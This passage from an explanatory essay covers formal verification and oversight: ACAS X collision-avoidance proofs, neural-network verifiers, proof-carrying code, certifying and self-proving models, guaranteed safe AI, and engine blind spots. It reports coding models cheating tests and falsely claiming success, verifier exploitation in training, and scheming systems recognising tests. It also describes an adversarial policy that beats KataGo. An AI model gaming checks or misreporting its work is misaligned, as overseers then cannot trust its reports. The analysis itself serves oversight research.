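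In a near-collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These events are too rare to measure safety from recorded flights alone, so the team built a statistical model from nine months of US radar data and used it to generate millions of encounters. With TCAS, the simulations had 3.60% as many near-collisions as with no system. With ACAS X, they had 1.48% as many, which is 59% fewer than with TCAS. About half of the near-collisions with ACAS X would not have happened without its advice.

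These figures depend on the version and the test. An earlier version reduced the risk by 47%, while the aviation news site The Air Current gives a figure of 20%. Simulations can also fail to reveal the optimiser's errors, since both rely on models of how pilots respond, so the team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an alert. One weakness of the 2012 version was that it gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. The developers had left these approaches out of the model because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake.

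### Where the advice is provably safe

Simulation can miss rare failures, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also sponsored a formal analysis. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) works out where each piece of advice is safe and compares these regions with the table. It does not try to prove that the advice is optimal.

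Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The slowest response that complies is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches that climb rate, and then hold it. Every other compliant response takes the aircraft at least as high. If the aircraft would pass safely over the intruder with the slowest response, it would also do so with any of the others.

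If the intruder is flying level at the same height, the aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds in this climb to get 100 feet above it. The advice is safe if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the intruder must need longer than 10.6 seconds. This argument is short enough for a person to follow, but no comparable argument shows that climbing is the *best* advice.

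The researchers proved the general result in KeYmaera, a proof assistant for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. If every piece of advice satisfies its safety condition, no near-collision can occur, no matter how often the advice changes or how the pilot complies with it. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a way to derive such conditions automatically.

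The proof uses a condition that refers to every future moment, which a program cannot test directly. The researchers therefore derived a second version that needs only simple arithmetic and proved that the two are equivalent. A program could then use the second version to check each table entry without predicting any flight paths.

### Billions of disagreements

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues counted a disagreement when the table's advice failed its safety condition and some other advice would have passed. They found 15.2 billion disagreements, or 2.3% of all combinations, for a pilot who responds after three seconds. The other 97.7% include situations in which no advice passes, so they are not all safe.

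In one disagreement, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot changes anything, the aircraft cross altitudes and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once passes within 67 feet of the intruder's height about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers set out to improve. They had independently found a similar case in simulations.

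Many other disagreements were harmless, because the table often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, while the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne*, added a check that allows for a later correction. The check, run under 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot, took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

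| Check | Combinations covered | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, first advice followed forever | 649 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| 2016, first advice followed forever | 196 billion, all with no earlier advice in force | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (nearly 8%) |
| 2016, later correction allowed | 649 billion | 32 to 899 million (at most 0.14%) |

The researchers passed the disagreements to the developers, who used many of them as stress tests. A disagreement does not prove that a collision would follow, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. In 2015 the two teams were also discussing ways to build the conditions into ACAS X, for example by checking each piece of advice in flight and replacing any that failed. Some researchers now propose requiring safety proofs for general AI systems too.

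The comparison covered only the points stored in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between them, and the advice that scores best between stored points may not be the best at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. The comparison also assumed straight-line flight by the intruder and perfect knowledge of both aircraft.

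*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the assumption about straight flight by treating the encounter as a game. As in the eight-turn game, the proof has to cover every choice the opponent could make. It shows that from certain starting positions, the pilot can avoid the intruder whatever it does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy works against an intruder that can always outmanoeuvre the aircraft.

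### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns. Its table was too large for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks did as well as the table in simulations. But the networks do not reproduce the table's scores exactly, so their advice is no longer guaranteed to be the best even under the model used to compute the table.

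One prototype uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is divided into nine ranges. Each network has 300 units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we knew which units give zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and checking it would mean solving a linear program. But there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of units that give zero.

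*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presents a solver that looks for an input on which a neural network violates a given property. The solver starts with the linear constraints and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input it finds, but when the solver reports that no such input exists, it supplies no certificate.

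Reluplex proved, for example, that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the networks tested never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice. It also found that most of the networks tested can give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower, though they never should. Some other checks ran out of time.

These properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a whole sequence. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, and found cases in which following the advice led to a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance and an intruder flying straight. The result shows that the separate properties do little to guarantee that aircraft avoid a collision. It doesn't show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

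Rounding can also undermine a proof. Reluplex and the computers that run neural networks both use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that an image-classifying network got wrong even though a verifier had certified that it would get them right. The differences between exact and rounded arithmetic were enough to cause the errors.

Omri Isac and colleagues addressed the verifier's part of this problem in 2022. They extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to produce certificates based on the same mathematics as the prices that prove a schedule optimal. This worked in almost all tests on the ACAS Xu networks. A certificate protects against errors in the verifier, but the drone's own computer still rounds when it runs the network. Researchers still use the 45 networks as a benchmark. *MUC-G4* (2025), for example, uses them to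 study how to verify compressed networks.

### What regulators accepted

The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, took effect in February 2020. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, Maggard (2023) argues for ACAS Xa on the grounds that it has a lower risk of near-collisions and gives fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. The standard classes incorrect or missing advice as a hazardous failure, so the software must meet the second-strictest of five levels of assurance. The FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than usual for that level, because pilots and air traffic controllers also watch for other aircraft.

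A standard for the drone version followed in March 2026. But in spring 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial ACAS X product. An article reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness in May says the system is already installed on commercial aircraft. The Air Current's account seems more likely, since Maggard's slides show that nobody had applied for certification by September 2023.

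Interest in ACAS X grew after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., in January 2025, about 300 feet above the ground. TCAS warned the airliner's crew of traffic 19 seconds before the impact, but below 1,000 feet it does not advise pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xa has the same limit, which its designers kept for the sake of crews trained on TCAS, so it would not have given the crew such advice either, however good its table was.

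The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has recommended that the FAA study a lower limit and, if it is safe, require aircraft that now carry TCAS to have ACAS X with that limit (AIN, 2026). The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, was still under development in January 2026. In simulations the NTSB (2026) presented, equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half, even with the airliner's limits unchanged. ACAS X needs ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. US lawmakers agreed on requirements for this equipment in November 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

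All the safety proofs for the airliner version assume that the pilot follows the advice. According to FAA figures from 2025, 65% of pilots comply when TCAS advises a climb and 70% when it advises a descent, and compliance is much lower near the ground. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a table optimised for one fixed response can be less safe when pilots respond differently. They extend the method to uncertain responses.

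Some studies suggest that pilots may also comply more often if they get fewer false alarms. In the three-state example, a higher penalty for alerts made a collision more likely because the pilot's response did not depend on the number of earlier alerts. With real pilots, the same change could make a collision less likely.

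## Programs and model outputs that carry their own proof

Researchers spent hundreds of hours proving when ACAS X's advice is safe, and they could compare their results with the table only after its developers had computed it. That is too slow for an overseer who receives new programs or answers every day. The overseer can instead make the supplier write the proofs and refuse anything that arrives without one. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s for programs from untrusted sources. Others have since applied it to the answers of neural networks, and some researchers want to apply it to the actions of powerful AI systems in general.

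### Proof-carrying code

An operating system has a kernel too, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. It is the part of the system with full control over the machine. Some programs run much faster inside it, but a faulty one can do damage anywhere. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed admitting such a program if it comes with a formal proof of its safety:

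1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the program may do, what it can rely on when it starts, and which rules of proof are valid.
2. The sender writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and attaches the proof.
3. The receiver works out from the program's instructions exactly which statement needs a proof, and checks the attached proof against that statement.
4. If the proof passes, the program runs at full speed with no further checks.

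The receiver derives the statement in step 3, so the sender cannot substitute an easier one. In Necula and Lee's introductory example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The seven-instruction example program adds one to the data word when the tag allows it. The receiver works backwards through the instructions and notes a condition for each use of memory. The program must have permission to read the tag and the data word and, if the tag is not zero, to write the data word. These conditions follow from the policy, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

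Suppose an attacker deletes the instruction that tests the tag. The statement to be proved now requires permission to write the data word whatever the tag is, so neither the old proof nor any other is valid. An attacker who changes the program and still gets past the checker has only produced another program that obeys the policy. A digital signature gives much less assurance, because it shows who sent a program, and trustworthy people also send faulty ones.

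Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, short programs that examine each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. The policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of working memory, write only to the working memory, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. The four filters select packets by their protocol (IP, ARP or TCP) and address:

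| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Finding one took five to ten seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. The usual filters of the time ran about ten times slower than the filters with proofs because the kernel interpreted them and checked every memory access. At 1,000 packets a second, the TCP filter was fast enough to make up for the time spent on its proof in just over a second when compared with the interpreted version. Compared with the fastest alternative, it took 28 seconds.

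The proof checker in Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* took up about five pages of C code. Necula notes that the receiver must also trust the safety policy, including the rules that turn instructions into a statement to prove. A later version, foundational proof-carrying code, starts from the basic laws of logic and makes the trusted components about ten times smaller.

Programs with loops were harder to prove safe because their proofs need an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand. They also warned that proofs could grow exponentially for programs with long series of conditions, though their own did not. A sender who cannot find a proof can add a safety check to the program, which makes it slightly slower but easier to prove safe. An AI system could similarly propose a slightly worse action that it can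 prove safe.

The Linux kernel accepts small programs in a format called eBPF without any proof that they are safe, so a part of the kernel called the verifier tries to establish this itself. The verifier grew from about 7,300 lines of code in 2019 to 17,900 in 2023, all of which has to be trusted. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also rejects some safe programs. A checker that receives a proof can be much smaller because it does not have to find the proof itself.

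None of these proofs shows that a program does its job. A filter that accepted the wrong packets would satisfy the same policy. Necula's example from 1997 is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its proof shows that it reads only valid memory and returns an integer if it finishes, so a function that always returned 0 would pass too.

### Answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a witness, or certificate, meant to prove that the answer is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues count more than 100 of these algorithms in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010). One of the oldest finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

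The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. This claim has two parts. One is that 53 divides both numbers, which is easy to check because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. The other is that no larger number does, and the obvious check is to try them all. The witness makes this unnecessary. It consists of the numbers 1 and −1, known as Bézout coefficients, and the overseer confirms that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

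Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this sum. It therefore divides 53 and cannot be larger than 53.

A false claim has no valid witness. If a system answers 51, the division fails. If it answers 1, the division succeeds, but the system also needs coefficients that make the sum equal to 1. No such coefficients exist, because the sum is always a multiple of 53, whatever the coefficients.

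The coefficients come from Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. For 46 and 39, the steps are 46 = 39 + 7, 39 = 5 × 7 + 4, 7 = 4 + 3 and 4 = 3 + 1. Substituting backwards from the last step gives 1 = 13 × 39 − 11 × 46, so the greatest common divisor is 1 and the coefficients are −11 and 13. An overseer who receives the coefficients can check the greatest common divisor with only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, however many steps the algorithm took.

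A bug led the developers of LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, to adopt certifying algorithms as a design principle. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) recount in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* that in 1991 LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a network of points and lines can be drawn without crossings. Two years later, a researcher sent the developers a drawing without crossings of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. The developers needed several days to find the mistake, because the program supplied a drawing whenever it answered "yes" but gave no evidence when it answered "no".

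The developers then made the program justify each "no" as well. In 1930, Kazimierz Kuratowski published a proof that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of two small patterns. One joins each of five points to all the others, and the other joins each of three points to each of another three. The lines may pass through extra points. The program now points out the pattern. A user has to understand why neither pattern can be drawn without crossings, but not the much harder proof that one of them is always there.

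McConnell and colleagues consider it essential that users have a simple checker and also understand why a valid witness proves the answer. This understanding requires one explanation for the whole method, which covers every answer, including those that have no short explanation of their own.

Even a short checker can be wrong. LEDA also has a program that chooses as many pairs as possible from a list of permitted pairs, with no item in more than one pair. The published checker for it never tested whether an item appeared twice, so it could have accepted an invalid answer. Alkassar and colleagues wrote a corrected version and proved formally that any answer it accepts has the most pairs possible.

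### Models that prove their answers

A neural network's accuracy is an average. If a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, a student with one answer from it still doesn't know whether that answer is wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, an ordinary program that people have written and analysed.

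The definition of a self-proving model combines two guarantees. The first is that the verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code. The second applies to the model and holds only on average over questions. A model is β-self-proving if, for questions drawn from a given source, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. At least a fraction β − s of its answers must then be correct.

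The error s applies to each false claim, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher than s. Suppose s is 1% and a model gets only 10 of 1,000 questions right. The verifier accepts the 10 correct answers if the model proves them, but it may also accept about 10 of the 990 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers could be false. With Bézout coefficients, s is zero, so every accepted answer is correct.

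Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of proofs that the verifier accepted. This requires a source of examples, such as Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. This needs no examples, but the model must already succeed occasionally to have something to learn from.

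They tested both methods on a small network with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with Euclid's intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers gets about two in 1,000 wrong, and the overseer cannot tell which two. The model in the last row gets about 14 wrong, but the verifier accepts 960 of its answers, all of them correct. The overseer knows to set aside the other 40, although 26 of those are also correct. The less accurate model is the better choice for a user who can ask again or work out the remaining cases another way.

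The run with verifier feedback took more than a month on a single graphics processor, whereas each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The verifier-feedback run started from a model that proved fewer than half of its answers. The models trained on intermediate steps did more than copy them, since they proved answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm could finish within the number of steps they had seen.

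This experiment shows that a network can learn to write proofs, but only for greatest common divisors, which an overseer could easily compute alone. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own model. For hard problems, researchers may be able to produce training examples by choosing a solution first and building a problem around it. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may then learn how the examples were constructed instead of how to solve problems in general.

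Developers now often train language models with rewards from automatic checks, which Amit and colleagues regard as an application of their second method. Soundness matters more in this kind of training because any output that passes is rewarded. If the verifier has a fault, a model that happens to exploit it will learn to do so more often.

### Programs written and proved by AI

Programming is the most obvious use for models that provide proofs with their outputs, because tests leave room for cheating. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. An overseer given a formal proof can check it instead of relying on the model's report.

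In 2025, language models' success at writing programs with proofs depended heavily on the programming language. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked models for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that finds many of the proof steps automatically, but on only 27% in Lean. In Verina, a smaller set of Lean tasks by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best model, given one attempt at each, wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks but completed proofs for only 3.6%.

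Models have improved greatly since then. The SAT checker from Philipp's agents and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were much larger jobs than any of these exercises. Writing the proof is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, and more depends on the specification.

Verina also tested whether models could write the specification, and the best model wrote a correct one for only about half of the tasks. A specification is too weak if some wrong program satisfies it. For example, if a specification for the greatest common divisor requires only that the output divide both inputs, a program that always returns 1 satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. Philipp's altered checker, which printed the wrong verdict, passed verification for a similar reason.

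Before anyone writes the program, an overseer can test the specification on examples to check that it accepts answers known to be right and rejects answers known to be wrong. The weak version fails this test for 212 and 159 because it accepts 1. An overseer can also ask a second AI system for a program that satisfies the specification but does something useless or harmful. Neither method can show that the specification is complete. Even if it describes the output perfectly, it may allow a program to run for far too long or send the inputs to an outsider.

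### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed in 2024 to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
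- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For a system that runs an electricity grid, the world model would cover power flow, changes in demand and equipment failures. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below some figure. The system could choose its actions by a search that nobody understands, as long as each action comes with a proof. ACAS X had all three parts on a small scale, with a model of flight, a minimum distance between aircraft, and a proof assistant.

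The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop the proposal. The plan in 2024 was to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and test the results in areas such as electricity grids.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model for most of the actions that matter. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the most serious threats from AI involve things like human biology and behaviour, and that nobody can model these in enough detail to prove much about them. The specification is just as difficult to write, because although engineers can define an overloaded power line, nobody has a formula for whether a message manipulates its reader.

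Supporters reply that a model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, such as any level of demand up to some maximum, instead of predicting everything. A proof that covers them all holds whichever one occurs. The specification only has to exclude serious harm, not define what is good, and AI systems could write much of the model and the specification for people to review. This reply is convincing for power grids and factories. But if a model allows for too much, almost nothing can be proved, and the verifier then rejects safe actions, as the one in Linux does. If a system gives people advice, probably nothing useful can be proved with a model that allows for every way they might react.

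A proof covers only what is in its model, even when the model is good. Necula and Lee left timing and the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, out of their model because these details seemed irrelevant to packet filters. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that uses those details. To save time, many processors execute instructions before they have determined whether the program will need them, and this leaves traces in the cache. By timing the cache, an attacker can work out the contents of memory that the program has no permission to read. On such a processor, a program could obey a memory policy like Necula and Lee's at every step and still leak secrets.

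Uncertainty about the world model can easily outweigh the risk bounded by the proof. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, an action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The real risk could then be slightly more than 1%, and a proof that lowered the bound to one in a billion would barely reduce it.

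The usual answer is to keep checking the model against what happens. If the grid behaves in a way the model rules out, a monitor hands control to a simpler system that people already trust. Engineers protect other machines this way, and it catches many modeling mistakes. But it requires a safe alternative and enough time to switch, and it fails if the harm comes without warning. A Spectre attack, for example, reads memory without disturbing anything an ordinary monitor would watch.

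Supporters also point out that every other method of judging a system's safety relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. A world model puts them in writing, so critics can look for what is missing. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not justify calling the result a guarantee.

### Tasks without a specification

For some tasks, nobody can say precisely what a correct answer would be. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider programs that have to meet a request in ordinary language that leaves much of what the user wants unstated. Since nobody can turn the request into a formal specification, they train a second neural network as the verifier, using examples of good and bad programs. The method then applies to far more tasks, but the verifier no longer comes with a proof of soundness. Its designers can measure how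 often it wrongly accepts bad programs among the examples they have, but a stronger prover may find other bad programs that it accepts.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in AI safety research. Many researchers hope that AI agents will do more and more of the work of making the next generation of AI safe. The agents would eventually help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

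Some parts of this work are what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, where experts agree on what counts as success. Fuzzy tasks have no such criterion, though people may still be good at judging them. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

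A formal proof probably cannot settle what an experiment shows about a system's real intentions. Developers cannot put a new system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or tests on weaker models. A proof could confirm that they calculated a test's results correctly, but not that honesty in the test predicts honesty later.

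Errors can also arise when evidence is combined. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming system one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only one time in 1,000. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the system recognizing that it is being tested, all three miss it one time in ten. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence could write a valid formal proof of the lower figure, which would be wrong by a factor of 100 even if every individual test result were correct.

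People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training with human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents that share the same training may also share blind spots, and some of their mistakes will look unfamiliar. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose an error, but here the error might be discovered only after developers have released a dangerous system.

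This argument concerns future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. It applies even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Proofs can still reduce the problem, because every crisp part that a machine checks leaves reviewers more time for the remaining judgements. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches to those judgements. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, though they would have to predict whether it does without being able to measure it. They could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, perhaps with competing AI systems pointing out each other's mistakes, but existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

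## Game programs whose search is not exhaustive

In chess and Go, unlike in AI safety research, the rules define exactly what counts as success. But the full games are far too large to search exhaustively, so the strongest programs examine a tiny share of the possible lines and play the move that looks best, without proof that it is. Most AI systems that search for an action also examine only some of the possibilities and have no proof that their choice is best.

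### An estimate built from estimates

The Go program KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short) follow the design of AlphaZero. A neural network takes a position and produces a policy, which gives each move a probability of being the best, and a value, which estimates who will win. A search then plays promising moves forward, evaluates the new positions with the same network, and averages the results. At every position it follows the move with the highest value of

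Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy's probability for the move, N and n are the numbers of visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves with a high P or relatively few visits.

Suppose the opponent has two replies, an expected one with a probability of 99.9% and a refutation with 0.1%. If the program starts by treating them as equally good, it first tries the refutation after about 1,000 visits to that position. Most positions deep in the search never receive that many. Even trying the refutation may not help if the network misjudges the position that follows.

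Stockfish, the other leading chess program, searches far more positions with a smaller network. It skips some lines because they cannot affect the result. It also skips others, or searches them less deeply, because they look unpromising, though they may turn out to matter.

Every position has a definite result with perfect play, so a win rate of 70% is never its true value. David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that win rates like this are easy to find in the program's opening book for the 9 × 9 board. Wu also spent months of computing on the 7 × 7 board, and considers the results very good guesses rather than a proof.

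### Marking the programs against perfect play

Tablebases provide an answer key for the last stage of chess. In 2021 Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every three- and four-piece position in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was still correct. The results for the 20.6 million four-piece positions were:

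| Leela's network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strongest available in May 2021 | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With three pieces, the strong network and a search of 400 visits made no mistakes at all.

In queen against rook, the search's remaining mistakes all came where the consequences of a move lay many moves ahead. The network alone did worst in rare kinds of position, probably because its training included few of them. For example, only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the network got 2% of these wrong, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

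Searching can also make a choice worse. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing White's pawn two squares wins, and the network ranked that move first without search. But the network slightly overrated a king move that only draws, and the search chose the king move until it had made about 2,700 visits. In another position, the network and the search both ranked a drawing move first, and the search took about 12,000 visits to correct the error.

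*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares the two programs on 18.4 million positions with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.5% of won positions and 1.7% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.3% and 1.1%. A search of 400 positions sharply reduced the errors in the endings where the researchers tried it.

Some of the mistakes came in positions that people find easy. With queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish went wrong in only 0.26% of the won positions, but in 87% of these mistakes the pawn was under attack, and people rarely miss the chance to take it. But the researchers set both programs to a rating of 2850, far below Stockfish's full strength, so its error rates are probably higher than they would be at full strength. Both programs have also improved since, and Stockfish's developers can now train its networks on more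 than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up during the game instead of emptying. But some Go endgames split into separate regions, and a program can solve each region exactly and combine the results. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, report a match between such a solver and KataGo from 120 positions that White wins by half a point with perfect play. As White, the solver won all 120 games, while KataGo, with a small search of 100 positions per move, won 109. In one position, KataGo did not settle on the only winning move even with a search of 200,000 positions, and it estimated the winning side's chance of winning at about one in three.

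For most positions in either game, people have no exact answers and must use one program to check another. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, includes twenty Go positions verified through repeated engine searches. It notes that these searches do not prove that only one move wins.

### Right moves with wrong scores

A program can find the right move without showing how good the move is. ChessBase gives an eight-piece position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black's only winning move is rook to a2. A strong engine on a modern laptop chose this move after a minute, but rated Black only slightly better. The eight-piece tables show a forced mate in 370 moves. (The fifty-move rule might turn such a slow win into a draw, in which case the low score would be appropriate for a tournament game.) An overseer who accepted only moves with a high score would have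 rejected the right one.

The opposite error occurs in fortresses, positions where the weaker side has fewer pieces but the stronger side cannot break through. An online essay, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, shows one in which White's extra rooks cannot achieve anything while Black safely moves the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until the fifty-move draw comes within reach of its search, and Leela does no better.

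A beginner can see that this position is a draw because the proof is short, like the one for the robot and the locked room. Black has a set of safe positions and can return to one of them whatever White does. The program searches millions of positions without using this argument.

According to a commenter on the essay, the fault has lasted because detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to Stockfish to justify the extra code. Detection methods exist, but each change has to pass a long series of test games against the current version, and fortresses are rare. The commenter thinks a slightly weaker Stockfish without this fault would not be hard to build. Developers who select changes by average results have little reason to fix a rare error, even a glaring one.

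### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by surrounding it. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

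The first attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training.

The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best professionals. At ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself. KataGo evaluates the group's safety incorrectly, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until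 a move or so before the group is captured.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

More search helps less than one might expect, because the search evaluates every line with the same network. If the network's errors were unrelated, averaging thousands of evaluations would largely cancel them out. But when the network misjudges looped groups in general, the average is wrong too, until the search reaches the capture itself.

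Wu suggests that the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops, which are rare in its training games. People can make the same mistake at first, but usually understand the idea after a few examples.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's training began to include games that start from hand-made positions with looped groups. At first these were 0.08% of the games, but they were enough to stop the existing attacker, which lost all 50 games against a 2023 version of KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again.

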